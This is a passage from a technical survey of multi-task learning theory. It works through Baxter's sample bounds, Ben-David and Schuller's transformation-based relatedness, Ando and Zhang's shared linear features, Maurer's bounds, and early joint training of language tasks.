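With ten features, the smallest possible value of d(n) is 11. For that value, a gap of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, Corollary 13 requires 8,800 × (22 × 5.39 + 4.38/n) examples per task, which is between 1.04 and 1.08 million depending on n. This is the favorable case, where so many tasks share the map that each task's examples only have to determine its own 11 parameters. The CCG dataset, the largest of the three language datasets in the first section, has fewer than 40,000 sentences.

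The single-task bound in the first section also requires many examples, about 450,000 for a VC dimension of 11 and the same gap and confidence, so joint training is not the reason this number is so large. Both formulas give large numbers because they cover the worst case and because their proofs lose constant factors at several steps.

The constants in Baxter's two "essentially tight" bounds can make them differ by a factor of 700,000. At a gap of 0.01 and 99 percent confidence, with d(n) = 11 and 1,000 tasks, the guarantee in Corollary 13 requires 149 million examples per task, while Theorem 14 shows only that about 200 are not enough.

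To prove from these theorems that joint training needs fewer examples than single-task learning, the lower bound for learning a task on its own would have to exceed the upper bound for joint training. For the network with 10,000 map parameters, with the same gap and confidence, the lower bound is at most 3 million examples, even if d(1) has its largest possible value. The upper bound for joint training is at least 149 million, however many tasks there are. The theorems therefore don't prove a benefit for this network, and could prove one only for a far larger map.

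The bounds support claims about how the number of examples grows. If the shared feature map doubles in size, the examples per task that go towards learning it also double, and doubling the number of tasks brings them back to the original number. This can help someone decide whether to collect more tasks or more examples of each, but not how many sentences to label.

### The demand for W tasks

The condition on the number of tasks matters only for features meant for future tasks, and it has weaker support. Ignoring constants, it requires 10,000 tasks for the example network, and the factor ln(1/ε)/ε² raises this to 2.3 million at a gap of 0.1. Baxter had no matching lower bound. He wrote that it would be useful to know whether order W tasks are necessary, but that he had "not yet been able to show" it. He suspected the bound was loose because of the role of the heads, whose size doesn't affect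 the number of tasks it requires.

For linear features the requirement is too high. Aliakbarpour and colleagues showed that the number of tasks only has to grow with the number of inputs, not with inputs times features. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, that means about 1,000 tasks instead of 10,000. However, their learner produces a procedure for learning new tasks rather than a feature map, and the description of that procedure is no simpler than the entire training data. They also showed that, when some map fits every task perfectly, k + 2 examples per task are enough to find good features, even though that is too few to learn any one of the training tasks well. But with so few examples, the number of tasks their bound requires grows exponentially with k.

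Baxter's own experiments gave evidence that fewer tasks can be enough. His ring-of-pixels environment had only 14 tasks, fewer than the number of parameters in almost any feature map for ten inputs, yet the features improved as the network learned more of the tasks. He found the same in a variant where the tasks depended on how many of the ten pixels were on, regardless of their position.

Baxter and Bartlett ran a more realistic test on printed Japanese in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*. They chose Japanese because English has too few characters to train on enough of them and still have some left for testing. They had 90,918 scanned images, some clean and some badly degraded, of 3,018 kanji. They trained a network on 400 yes/no tasks of the form "is this character X?", using 90 percent of the images and keeping the rest for testing. The tasks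 shared one set of features, and the average error across them was 2.85 percent.

They then combined the weights of the 400 heads into a measure of distance between images, which is small when the heads give two images similar outputs. To recognize a test image, they copied the label of the nearest training image. This method had an error of 7.5 percent when telling apart all 3,018 characters. A research group in Buffalo had reached an error of 4.8 percent on the same data with features and a matching procedure designed by hand.

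According to Baxter's 2000 paper, the feature map had several hundred thousand parameters, so the 400 training tasks were roughly a thousandth of W. Even all 3,018 characters would have been far fewer than Theorem 8 requires. The paper cites similar results by Intrator and Edelman and by Thrun, and says the gap may exist because all such general bounds are loose or because the analysis could be tighter.

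The test was a little easier than "unseen characters" suggests. The network learned its features partly from images of the other 2,618 characters, grouped into one class that it had to distinguish from the 400. The 7.5 percent is also an average over all the characters, including those 400. The matching step used labeled images of the new characters, about 27 for each on average.

The tasks were also all similar. They had the same two labels, their images came from one database, and characters outside the 400 are made of the same kinds of strokes as those inside. A feature that detects a stroke in one character is likely to be useful for hundreds of others. Part-of-speech tagging and sentence compression have no such obvious shared parts, so the success with 400 kanji tasks is poor evidence that features learned from a few hundred varied language tasks would work on a new one.

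## 2002 to 2008: Ben-David and Schuller's definition of related tasks

In Baxter's theory, tasks are related if some class in the learner's family suits them all, and the usual way to find out is to train on them. Shai Ben-David and Reba Schuller wanted a definition that did not depend on the outcome of training. They wrote that earlier theory started by assuming that the tasks are "algorithmically related", meaning that a particular learning algorithm gives similar results on them. Ben-David and Schuller instead compared the distributions that generate the examples. Someone who knows where the data come from can often judge their similarity before training.

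The idea grew out of a practical problem with databases. In 2002, Ben-David, Johannes Gehrke and Schuller presented *A Theoretical Framework for Learning from a Pool of Disparate Data Sources* at the data-mining conference KDD. Their example was a diagnostic tool that learns from the records of many hospitals, which record the same facts in different ways. People usually wrote translations between the formats by hand, and the paper offered a framework for learning from all the records without explicit translations. In 2003 Ben-David and Schuller presented the approach as a theory of multi-task learning, and in 2008 the journal *Machine Learning* published a version by Ben-David and Borbely (Schuller's later surname).

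### Tasks that differ by a transformation of the inputs

The standard example is a set of sensors that record the same phenomenon but are calibrated differently. Suppose the task is to predict from a thermometer reading whether a machine will fail that day, and thermometer B always reads 2 degrees higher than thermometer A. If the machine fails on a day when A reads 71 degrees, B reads 73 degrees, so the input changes between thermometers but the label stays the same.

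The formal definition starts with a set F of functions that turn one input into another. For a task P and a function f in F, the transformed task f[P] gives each set T of labeled examples the probability

f[P](T) = P( { (f(x), y) : (x, y) in T } )

Two tasks P₁ and P₂ are F-related if F contains some f for which P₁ = f[P₂] or P₂ = f[P₁]. If P is the task for thermometer A and f subtracts 2, then f[P] is the task for thermometer B. The probability that B reads 73 and the machine fails equals the probability that A reads 71 and the machine fails. The learner has to know F, but not which f connects which tasks. In the example, it knows that the thermometers may be off by some constant, but not by how much.

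This definition is demanding. Since f changes only the inputs, two tasks with different label sets cannot be F-related. Tasks with the same labels must also have the same proportion of each label. If 30 percent of patients at one hospital have a disease and 5 percent at another, no translation of the records makes the two tasks F-related. The distribution of inputs must also match after the translation. Thermometers on two machines that run at different temperatures do not meet this requirement, because their readings differ by more than calibration.

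The theorems also require F to be a group of transformations, meaning that it contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. Shifts by any number of degrees form a group, but shifts of at most 2 degrees don't. With that limit, if A reads 2 degrees above B and B reads 2 degrees above C, then A reads 4 degrees above C, so A and C are not related although each is related to B. When F is a group this can't happen, and every task belongs to exactly one set of mutually related tasks. *A Foliated View of Transfer Learning* (2020) builds on the same structure. If a new task is known to be related to earlier ones, a learner only has to search within their set.

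The last condition is that the hypothesis class must be closed under F. This means that if h is in the class and f is in F, then the class also contains h∘f, the function that applies f to the input and then applies h. Rules of the form "the machine fails above c degrees" are closed under shifts, because shifting the reading only changes c. Ordinary fully connected neural networks are closed under both shifts and rotations. Their first layer computes weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, so a shift of the inputs changes only the constants, and a rotation changes only the weights.

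### First the group, then the function

Ben-David and Schuller use the set of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes as an example of a hypothesis class. Suppose several factories run the same type of machine, and each measures temperature and pressure with its own gauges. The machine is safe within a certain range of temperature and pressure, so the safe readings fill a rectangle. Each factory's gauges are off by unknown amounts, so the rectangle is in a different place in each factory's data, but its width and height are the same. Here F consists of all shifts of the two readings.

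The algebraic group F divides the whole class into non-overlapping sets of functions. Two functions belong to the same set if one is the other combined with a transformation in F. For the factories, one set contains all rectangles that are 30 degrees wide and 2 bar high, and another contains all those that are 25 degrees wide and 2 bar high. The sets are a family of hypothesis classes in Baxter's sense, but F determines the family, so nobody has to guess it separately.

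The learner then works in two steps.

1. For each group, find the function in it that fits each task's examples best, and average these lowest training errors over the tasks. Choose the group with the lowest average.
2. Within that group, choose the function with the lowest training error on the examples of the target task, which is the one the learner wants to do well on.

In the example, all the factories together determine the size of the rectangle, and the target factory's own data determine its position.

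The temperature readings alone show how this helps. Suppose the target factory has safe readings at 22 and 41 degrees and unsafe ones at 5 and 60. The lower limit could be anywhere between 5 and 22, and the upper limit anywhere between 41 and 60. If we know from the other factories that the safe range is 30 degrees wide, the lower limit must be between 11 and 22, and the upper limit is 30 degrees above it.

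A neural network built on this plan would give each task its own small adjustment to the input, then share all later layers, including the output layer, across tasks. Hard parameter sharing instead shares the first layers and gives each task its own head.

### Why the best group is the same for every task

A group's best error on a task is the lowest true error that any function in the group has on it. The method relies on the lemma that every group has the same best error on any two F-related tasks.

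To prove this, suppose each input in task B is f applied to an input in task A, with the same label. Then h makes a mistake on an example of task B exactly when h∘f makes a mistake on the corresponding example of task A. Since h∘f is in the same group as h, the group can achieve on A any error it achieves on B, so its best error on A is no higher than on B. F also contains the inverse of f, so the same argument works in the other direction, and the two best errors are equal.

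The lemma turns Baxter's guarantee for the average into one for each task. A group's best error is the same on all n F-related tasks, so a bound on the average of these errors is also a bound for each task.

The rest of the proof is a chain of inequalities. Call the group that contains the best function for the target task the ideal group. Suppose that the examples are numerous enough for Baxter's bound to hold with a gap of ε₂ in both directions. Then

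best error of the chosen group on the target
≤ average lowest training error of the chosen group + ε₂
≤ average lowest training error of the ideal group + ε₂
≤ best error of the ideal group on the target + 2ε₂

The first and third lines follow from Baxter's bound and the lemma. The second holds because the learner chose the group with the lowest average. Step two is ordinary single-task learning inside the chosen group, and it adds at most 2ε₁ if the target task has enough examples for a gap of ε₁. The result is

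true error on the target ≤ lowest true error in the whole class on the target + 2(ε₁ + ε₂)

The right-hand side starts with the lowest error the target task could reach with the entire class, which is also the benchmark for a single-task learner. Baxter's theorems compare the joint learner only with the best class the tasks could share, which may suit none of them. When tasks are F-related, sharing a group doesn't raise the lowest error each task can reach.

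The section on Baxter's model used two tasks on two-bit inputs, each with a different bit as its label. Sharing a feature map between them led to an average error of 0.25. Swapping the bits turns one task into the other, so the tasks are F-related if F contains the swap and the transformation that changes nothing. F then puts the two functions that copy a bit in one group and the two that reverse a bit in another. The first group fits both tasks perfectly. The learner still has two classes of two functions each, so it saves as many examples as it did with a shared feature map, without the extra error.

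In step two, the ordinary single-task bound assumes that the learner chose the group without looking at the target's examples. Xu, Chen and Li (2013), in *Least Square Regularized Regression for Multitask Learning*, meet this condition by using only the other tasks' examples to choose the group. A learner can use the target's examples in both steps by splitting them into two parts, one for each step.

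The proof uses F-relatedness only through the lemma, so a similar guarantee holds when the tasks depart slightly from F-relatedness. Suppose the gauges have slightly different random errors, and each group's best error on the target differs from its best error on any other task by at most γ. The same chain of inequalities then holds with an extra 2γ at the end. If γ is 0.01, the guarantee is worse by 0.02, regardless of the amount of data.

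### The number of examples

Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, restate the 2008 theorem for a learner that meets its tasks one after another. Let D be the VC dimension of the whole class and g the largest VC dimension of any single group. There are n F-related tasks besides the target. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the target task has at least

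(64/ε₁²) · [ 2g · ln(12/ε₁) + ln(8/δ) ]

examples, and each of the other n tasks has at least

(88/ε₂²) · [ 2·d(n) · ln(22/ε₂) + (1/n) · ln(8/δ) ]

where d(n) is Baxter's multi-task VC dimension for the family of groups. The second formula is his Corollary 13 with δ halved, because each step may fail with probability δ/2. Benavides-Prado and Riddle print 1/2 in place of 1/n and define d(n) as the largest VC dimension of a group. With those two changes the formula would no longer depend on the number of tasks, so the version above follows Baxter.

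The number of examples needed from the target task depends on g instead of D because those examples only have to pick out a function within one group. The number needed from the other tasks depends on d(n). This is at least g because all n tasks can use the group with the largest VC dimension, and at most D because each task's function must come from the whole class.

For rectangles, we can work out all three numbers by hand. The VC dimension D of the whole class is 4. Four points arranged in a diamond can receive every labeling, because for any subset of them, some rectangle contains exactly those points. No set of five points can, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points contains all five.

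Rectangles of one fixed size have VC dimension 3, so g is 3. If they could label four points in every way, each point would have to be the only leftmost, rightmost, highest or lowest one, since otherwise any rectangle around the other three would contain it. To accept all four points, the rectangle must be at least as tall as the vertical distance between the highest and lowest points. To accept only the leftmost and rightmost points, it must fit between the highest and lowest points, so it must be shorter than that distance, and no fixed height meets both conditions. Three points can be labeled in every way if, for example, one is leftmost, one is rightmost and one is highest, and all three fit inside the rectangle with room to spare.

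With two tasks, d(n) falls to its minimum of 3. Suppose that both tasks had four points and the family could produce every labeling of all eight. Compare the vertical distance between the highest and lowest points in each task. If the first task accepts only its leftmost and rightmost points while the second accepts all four of its own, the shared height must be less than the first task's distance and at least the second's, so the first distance is larger. Swapping the labelings shows that the second distance is larger, which is a contradiction.

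For rectangles in the plane, the theorem gives no useful advantage over training on the target alone, because the reduction from 4 to 3 is too small to make up for learning in two steps. Suppose the final error may be at most 0.1 above the lowest possible, with 95 percent confidence. A learner that trains on the target alone can use this whole margin for one choice, and the single-task formula of step two, applied to the whole class, requires 1.2 million examples. The two-step learner has to divide the margin between choosing a group and choosing a function. If it divides the margin equally, the target task needs 4.3 million examples. If it reserves nine tenths of the margin for choosing the function, the target needs about 15,000 fewer examples than the 1.2 million, but each of the other factories needs about 180 million.

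### When the bound beats training alone

The bound favors joint training when the groups are much smaller than the whole class. Suppose technicians clamp a ring of 1,024 sensors around each of many pipes to detect cracks, and the ring is turned by an unknown amount each time. F is the set of 1,024 rotations. The hypothesis class contains all rules that compare a weighted sum of the 1,024 readings with a threshold, so D is 1,025. Each group contains the rotated versions of a single rule, so it has at most 1,024 functions. Labeling 11 inputs in every possible way would take 2,048 functions, so g is at most 10.

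A counting argument limits d(n). First fix how far each of the n rings is turned. The tasks then all use one function on their nm inputs, once these have been turned back. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, a class of VC dimension D can label nm inputs in at most (enm/D)ᴰ ways, provided that nm is at least D. The rings can be turned in 1,024ⁿ ways, so the family produces at most 1,024ⁿ · (enm/D)ᴰ labelings. It needs 2ⁿᵐ to produce them all, which is possible only if

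m ≤ log₂ 1,024 + (D/n) · log₂(enm/D)

The first term is 10, the number of yes/no questions it takes to identify one of the 1,024 rotations. Each task needs enough data of its own to cover this term, as it does for the head in Baxter's k + W/n. The data requirement for the rule, D, is divided among the n tasks.

With the same margin of 0.1, divided equally between the two steps, and 95 percent confidence, the formulas give:

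| Other tasks | d(n) is at most | Examples for the target | Examples for each other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,025 | 288 million | none |
| 10 | 331 | 13 million | 632 million |
| 100 | 47 | 13 million | 90 million |
| 1,000 | 15 | 13 million | 29 million |

As with Baxter's bounds, only the ratios are informative. The target needs 22 times fewer examples than it would alone, however many other tasks there are, provided that each of those has enough data. With ten other tasks, each of them needs more data than it would take to learn that task alone, so the arrangement makes sense only if the target is short of examples and the others have plenty. With a hundred other tasks, each pipe can be the target in turn and needs about 103 million examples for both steps, roughly a third of what it needs alone.

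For a large enough hypothesis class, the theorem's upper limits and Baxter's lower bound together prove a benefit over single-task learning, which the upper limits alone can't do. With 1,024 rotations, g is at most 10 however large the class is, so the number of target examples needed doesn't grow with D. For a margin of 0.01 and 99 percent confidence, the target needs about 416 million examples if the other tasks have unlimited data. By the lower bound, a learner that trains on the target alone and picks its function from the class can fail with fewer than about 16·D examples. Once D exceeds about 26 million, as it could for a very large neural network, there are tasks that the two-step method is guaranteed to learn from 416 million examples and a single-task learner is not. Baxter's results for arbitrary sets of tasks don't guarantee such a benefit for a specific task.

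The possible gain depends on F. If F contains only the transformation that changes nothing, each group has one function, which saves the most examples but applies only to identical tasks. If the factories' gauges differ in scale as well as offset, F has to include stretches as well as shifts, which together can turn any rectangle into any other. All rectangles then belong to one group, so g and D are both 4 and there is nothing to choose in step one. As F grows, the definition covers more tasks, but related tasks have less in common.

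The VC dimension is also too coarse to capture some gains, so joint training may help even when the bound shows no advantage. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and so do intervals of a fixed length. For a factory that measures only temperature, the theorem therefore shows no gain from using the other factories' data. Yet in the example above, knowing that the safe range was 30 degrees wide helped to locate its limits.

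### Numerical outputs and tasks in sequence

Ben-David and Schuller's theorem covers yes/no labels. Xu and colleagues extended the two-step method to regression, in which the output is a number. Their learner chooses among many function spaces, each with its own setting σ. For example, σ could be the width of the bell curves from which the learner builds its functions, which controls how quickly the functions can vary. The transformations in F, such as translations and rotations of the plane, must leave each space and its measure of function size unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved that the best σ is then the same for every task, so the learner can choose σ with the data of the other n − 1 tasks and use the target's data only to fit the function. If the number of tasks grows fast enough with the number of examples per task, choosing σ from the data adds a negligible amount to the sampling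 error, compared with fixing σ in advance.

Benavides-Prado and Riddle applied the lemma to a learner that gets its tasks one at a time. When a new task arrives, the learner already has a group that it chose using earlier tasks, so only step two remains. They argue that later tasks should benefit more, because the learner has seen more of the environment by then. They also consider the reverse, in which the learner revisits an old task after later ones have improved its choice of group. The guarantee requires all the tasks to be F-related and each to have enough examples, so it doesn't cover learning a new task from a few examples.

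F-relatedness is a yes-or-no property of two tasks, so it fits poorly when tasks have something in common but no exact transformation between them. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2014), in *Task-group Relatedness and Generalization Bounds for Regularized Multi-task Learning*, proposed measures that compare groups of tasks and can be positive, negative or zero. One describes whether a large generalization gap in some tasks becomes more or less likely when the gaps in the others are small. A negative value means that the groups help each other, which makes the bound tighter. The bound limits the probability that at least one task has a large gap, so it also covers individual tasks and not just the average. But the measures depend on the functions the learner may choose and how it ties the tasks together, as well as on the data, so they lack the distinctive feature of Ben-David and Schuller's definition,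 which let people judge relatedness from the source of the data alone.

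## 2005 to 2016: shared linear structure, and relatedness read off the training error

Ben-David and Schuller's definition requires an exact transformation from one task's inputs to another's, and few language tasks are related this way. A looser assumption is that a few combinations of the inputs are useful for all the tasks, and that each task weighs them differently. Ando and Zhang (2005), in *A Framework for Learning Predictive Structures from Multiple Tasks and Unlabeled Data*, built a learning method on this assumption, proved a bound for it and tested it mainly on text. They wanted to make up for a shortage of labeled text by using unlabeled text, which is easy to get.

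### A private part and a shared part

Their predictors are linear. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. (In this section, d is the number of inputs and not a VC dimension.) In text, one of the numbers might be 1 if the previous word is "Mr" and 0 otherwise, so d can be very large. For an input x, each task computes

score = w·x + v·(Θx)

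Θ is a matrix with k rows and d columns that all tasks share. It turns the d inputs into k features, so it is a feature map with W = k·d parameters. The k weights in v are the task's head. The d weights in w apply directly to the original inputs and belong to that task alone. Joint training chooses Θ and every task's w and v to minimize the sum, over all tasks, of

average loss on the task's examples + λ · (sum of the squared weights in w)

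The penalty λ applies only to the private weights w, so a task incurs no penalty if the shared features are enough for it. A task that needs something else can still use the original inputs, but its weights on them are penalized.

In the two-bit case from the section on Baxter's model, a shared map that passed on only one bit left one task's predictor no better than guessing. In Ando and Zhang's model, that predictor could put its own weight on the missing bit. Unhelpful features in Θ therefore do limited damage, and Ando and Zhang expected a few of them to have only a minor effect.

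*Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* (Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil, 2005) defines relatedness differently. One of its penalties adds up the squared differences between the weights of every pair of tasks, which pulls the weights towards each other. Suppose one task gives two words the weights 2 and 2, and another gives them −2 and −2. The tasks give opposite answers, and the penalty is large because their weights are far apart. In Ando and Zhang's model the two tasks share the same structure, since both depend only on the sum of the two inputs.

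### Finding the shared directions

It is hard to find the best Θ, w and v all at once, because Θ and v are multiplied together. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep Θ fixed and train each task separately. Add up its private and shared parts to get one list of d weights for the task.
2. Put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix, and find the k directions that together reproduce the columns most closely. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, does this. The k directions become the new rows of Θ.

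Repeating the steps never makes the total loss worse, but Ando and Zhang found that one round was usually enough.

For example, suppose three tasks give the words "striker" and "goalkeeper" the weights (2, 2), (3, 3) and (−1, −1). All three pairs lie on one line, so with k = 1 the only row of Θ is (0.71, 0.71), and the shared feature is proportional to the total number of times the two words occur. If a new task has a few labeled texts that mention strikers but never goalkeepers, a model can use them to learn a single weight for the shared feature, and that weight also applies to goalkeepers.

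Ando and Zhang apply principal component analysis to trained predictors, so it finds directions that helped to predict some label. The analysis is more often applied to the inputs, where it finds the directions in which they vary most, and these may be useless for predicting any label.

### What more tasks buy

Their theorem bounds the average generalization gap over n tasks with m examples each. The bound depends on a capacity divided by m, as in Baxter's work, though they define capacity a little differently. For the linear model, the logarithm of the capacity at precision ε is at most of the order of

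A²/ε² + k · ln(1 + B/ε) + (1/n) · k·d · ln(1 + B/ε)

where A limits the size of the private weights and B the size of the head's weights. The last two terms are Baxter's k + W/n again, with W = k·d. With 50 features and 100,000 inputs, Θ has 5 million parameters. Ten tasks would have to cover 500,000 of them each, but 3,288 tasks only about 1,500 each.

The term with A comes from the private weights. It doesn't fall with n, because each task's private weights have to be learned from that task's own examples. A can be small if Θ captures most of what the tasks need. A larger k makes that easier but raises the other two terms.

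Like Baxter's bound for a fixed set of tasks, the theorem covers the average over the tasks and holds whether or not they are related. It shows that more tasks make the estimate of the best shared Θ more reliable, but not how good that Θ is for any particular task.

### Thousands of tasks from one pool of text

Few people have thousands of labeled datasets, so Ando and Zhang made their tasks from unlabeled text. They hid a word and trained a predictor to decide from the surrounding words whether the hidden word was, for example, "people". Each word in the vocabulary gives one such yes/no task, and the labels come from the text.

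*A High-Performance Semi-Supervised Learning Method for Text Chunking* (Ando and Zhang, 2005), a shorter companion paper, lists their tasks for finding names of people, organizations, places and other things in news text. Ando and Zhang used 3,000 word-prediction tasks, 1,000 each for the previous, current and next word. They made another 288 by training four classifiers on the labeled data, each with a different part of the features, and running them on the unlabeled text. Each of these 288 tasks is to predict whether a classifier's top two guesses are a particular ordered pair of labels, using only features that the classifier did not use. With nine possible labels, there are 72 such pairs for each classifier.

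These tasks suit the theory much better than a typical collection of language datasets does. They all have yes/no labels, use text from the same sources, and need heads of the same small size. They number in the thousands, with millions of words to train on. By contrast, Bingel and Søgaard had ten tasks with label sets of very different sizes.

However, the word-prediction tasks violate one of the theorem's conditions, that each task has its own independent examples, because they all use the same text. Extra tasks therefore add no new inputs, and the argument for dividing the Θ term by n no longer applies as it stands. Dividing the 27 million words of English text among the 3,288 tasks would come closer to the theorem's assumption, but would leave each task only about 8,200 words.

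The theorem also does not cover the target task, which is the one Ando and Zhang cared about. They learned Θ from the artificial tasks, fixed it, and then trained w and v on the target task's labeled examples. An average over the artificial tasks guarantees nothing about the target, and they write that their theory "does not directly apply" to this use. They describe the method as a bet that some structure is useful for both the artificial tasks and the target.

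They use a toy case to illustrate why this might work. Suppose every document has two words and is about either sport or business. The second word is one of 5,000 sports words or 5,000 business words. The first word is sometimes neutral and sometimes typical of the topic, and once the topic is known, neither word gives any further information about the other. A predictor that guesses the first word from the second will then give all 5,000 sports words the same weights, because each is an equally good clue. Θ merges them into one feature, and does the same for the business words. After that, one labeled document on each topic is enough to classify every document. Without Θ, 100 labeled documents would cover at most 100 of the 10,000 second words.

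Ando and Zhang (2007), in *Two-View Feature Generation Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved a theorem based on this intuition for inputs with two parts. Under their model of how the parts arise, the best possible predictor is a linear combination of a few features that can be built from unlabeled data.

### The language experiments

The experiments compared two versions of the same learner with the same input features, one using only labeled data and the other also using Θ. The difference in their performance directly measures the benefit over single-task learning for the target task, which the theorem does not determine.

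| Target task | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | With Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics (accuracy) | 100 documents | 17,000 documents | 32.0 | 54.1 |
| Newsgroup topics (accuracy) | 1,000 documents | 17,000 documents | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Reuters topics (F) | 100 documents | 20,000 documents | 48.5 | 60.1 |
| Reuters topics (F) | 1,000 documents | 20,000 documents | 71.4 | 73.7 |
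| English names (F) | 10,000 words | 27 million words | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| English names (F) | 204,000 words | 27 million words | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| German names (F) | 207,000 words | 35 million words | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| Phrase chunking (F) | 212,000 words | 15 million words | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 23,000 words | 1 million words | 91.1 | 93.1 |

All results are percentages. F combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system finds. Phrase chunking splits sentences into phrases of eleven types, such as noun phrases. The topic results are averages over ten random choices of labeled documents.

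Θ helped on every task, and it helped most where labels were scarce, which is also where Baxter's bounds favor sharing most strongly. The result for English names beat the previous best of 88.8, which came from a system that relied on lists of names and an extra 1.7 million labeled words. The directions in Θ were often easy to interpret. In the name experiment, one direction gave large weights to "Ltd", "Inc" and "Plc", another to "Peter", "Charles" and "Jose", and a third to the names of months.

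Ando and Zhang also tried co-training, in which two classifiers with different features label new text for each other, and self-training, in which one classifier does this alone. Even with the best settings and stopping point, these methods scored 85.4 on English names with the full training set, slightly below the score without unlabeled text. Both methods use their mistaken labels as training data, whereas in Ando and Zhang's method a classifier's mistakes affect only which features Θ contains.

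The choice of artificial tasks mattered too. With 100 labeled newsgroup documents, word-prediction tasks alone raised accuracy to 53.6%, while tasks built from a classifier's top two guesses raised it to 47.4%. With 1,000 documents, the classifier-based tasks did better, at 72.5% against 69.1%, presumably because the classifier had become more reliable. Choosing the tasks requires an educated guess about what will help.

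### Relatedness as a low training error

Maurer proposed a way to check such guesses. In his bound for a finite set of feature maps and heads, quoted in the first section, the average true error is at most the average training error plus a term for the gap. Only the training error depends on how well the tasks fit together. So he suggested the "operational definition" that tasks are related, relative to a given set of maps and heads, if joint training can make this error very small.

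This definition applies to many more cases than F-relatedness because it does not require a transformation between the tasks or advance knowledge of how they are similar.

Maurer's definition can't help someone decide whether to collect data from another factory, as Ben-David and Schuller's could, because it measures relatedness only after training.

The training error also depends on things other than relatedness. Ten copies of one task with a random fifth of the labels wrong are perfectly related, yet with plenty of examples their training error will stay near 0.20. Conversely, a head with ten features and a constant can usually fit any labels on 11 examples, so with that little data per task, even tasks with coin-flip labels would look related. The gap term would be large in that case, so readers need to consider both parts of the bound together. In the noisy case, it helps to compare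 the joint training error with that of separate training, since separate models can't get far below 0.20 either.

Maurer's main results concern linear feature maps like Ando and Zhang's. Their bound grows with the number of inputs, which is awkward for text, where every extra vocabulary word adds inputs. For inputs of length at most 1 and a map that keeps k directions, Maurer bounds the average gap by

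(8·√k / (γ·√m)) · √(S + 1/n)

plus a small term for bad luck. Here γ is a safety margin: the training error also counts, in part, examples that the model gets right by less than γ. S measures how concentrated the inputs are. It is at most 1, and it equals 1/√r if they are spread evenly over r directions. Adding inputs therefore does not by itself make the bound worse.

He used a slightly sharper version to ask when joint training has a better bound than separate training. Suppose each input is a mixture of a useful signal, with share s, and noise, with share 1 − s. The signal is spread over k directions and the noise over r others. Under some further simplifying assumptions, the joint bound is lower if

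√k · s² + k/√r + k/n < 1

With 5 useful directions, a signal share s of 0.3, noise in 10,000 directions and 100 tasks, the left side is about 0.30, and the joint bound is about 55 percent of the separate one. Without noise, s is 1 and the condition fails for any number of tasks. Maurer concludes that joint training is worthwhile when the data are very noisy, the noise has many dimensions, there are many tasks, and the useful information for all of them lies in a few directions, but that it brings no advantage in many other situations. However, comparing two upper bounds can't prove that either method does better.

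### Half-spaces: when sharing provably wins

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 2016, replaces one of those upper bounds with a lower bound. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Each task divides the sphere with a flat plane through its center and labels one half yes and the other no, without noise. The planes differ between tasks, but the directions perpendicular to these planes all lie in an unknown subspace of k dimensions.

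A joint learner estimates this subspace from n tasks with m examples each, and then uses it to learn new tasks from m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on new tasks is at most

√( √(2π) · ( k·√(d/n) + √(k/m) ) ) + √( 8·ln(4/δ) / n )

The term with d comes from having to find the subspace, and it vanishes as the number of tasks grows. The rest depends on k and m, so with enough tasks, each task still needs many more examples than there are shared features, but it doesn't need more examples than there are input dimensions.

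A learner that trains on one task alone has no such help. If m is less than d, its examples span only m of the d dimensions, and it has no information about the rest. For any learner that treats all directions alike, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

(1/π) · ( √(1 − m/d) − √( ln(1/δ) / d ) )

This covers all kernel methods, including support vector machines. It excludes learners that favor particular coordinates, such as those that set most weights to zero.

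According to Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, the upper bound for joint learning is below this lower bound when k is much smaller than m, m is much smaller than d, and n is much larger than k²d. If m is too small, joint learning can't fit the heads, and if m approaches d, separate learning may do well.

For d = 100,000, k = 2, δ = 0.0001 and 10,000 examples per task, separate learning has an error of at least 0.30, and joint learning with 100 billion tasks has an error of at most 0.20. The two bounds meet at about 870 million tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, they prove an advantage for joint learning only between about 1,300 and 87,000 examples per task. The three authors attribute the huge numbers partly to loose estimates in both bounds.

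Ben-David and Schuller's theory would not capture this advantage. Any half-space on the sphere can be rotated into any other, so the tasks are all F-related if F is the set of rotations. But F then puts every half-space in a single group, so the learner has nothing to choose in the first step. The advantage comes from the half-spaces' normal vectors lying in a common low-dimensional subspace, and a learner that doesn't know the subspace can't build it into F.

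In simulations, far smaller numbers were enough. With 50 inputs, 2 or 5 shared directions, and between 5 and 150 tasks and examples per task, joint learning beat separate learning when there were many tasks with few examples each. This pattern resembled the formulas' predictions and also held for 50 new tasks. Adding noise to the labels reduced the advantage somewhat. Giving the model 5 directions when the tasks had only 2 did little harm. Giving it 2 when they had 5 hurt it badly, although it still beat separate learning when there were many tasks with few examples each.

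The joint training error stayed below 0.1 in every run and averaged less than 0.04, so the tasks were related by Maurer's definition, as they were by design in the simulation. The low error was informative because the joint model had only 300 weights to fit 2,000 labels, with 100 tasks, 20 examples per task and 2 shared directions. A model trained on one task alone had 50 weights for 20 labels, so it could fit any labels perfectly.

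## 2008 to 2018: what happened when language tasks were trained together

Ando and Zhang made thousands of small tasks from unlabeled text, but most NLP researchers wanted to combine the labeled datasets they already had. These datasets were few and had very different labels. Neural networks with hard parameter sharing made them easy to combine. Between 2008 and 2018, several groups compared such networks with single-task networks to measure the benefit of training tasks together, which Baxter's theorems do not determine.

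### Sharing word vectors

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, focused on semantic role labeling, the task of marking who did what to whom. They trained it together with up to four other tasks. Three came from Ando and Zhang's experiments: part-of-speech tagging, chunking and name recognition. The fourth was either recognizing words with related meanings or simple language modeling, which meant distinguishing real stretches of Wikipedia from copies with a random middle word.

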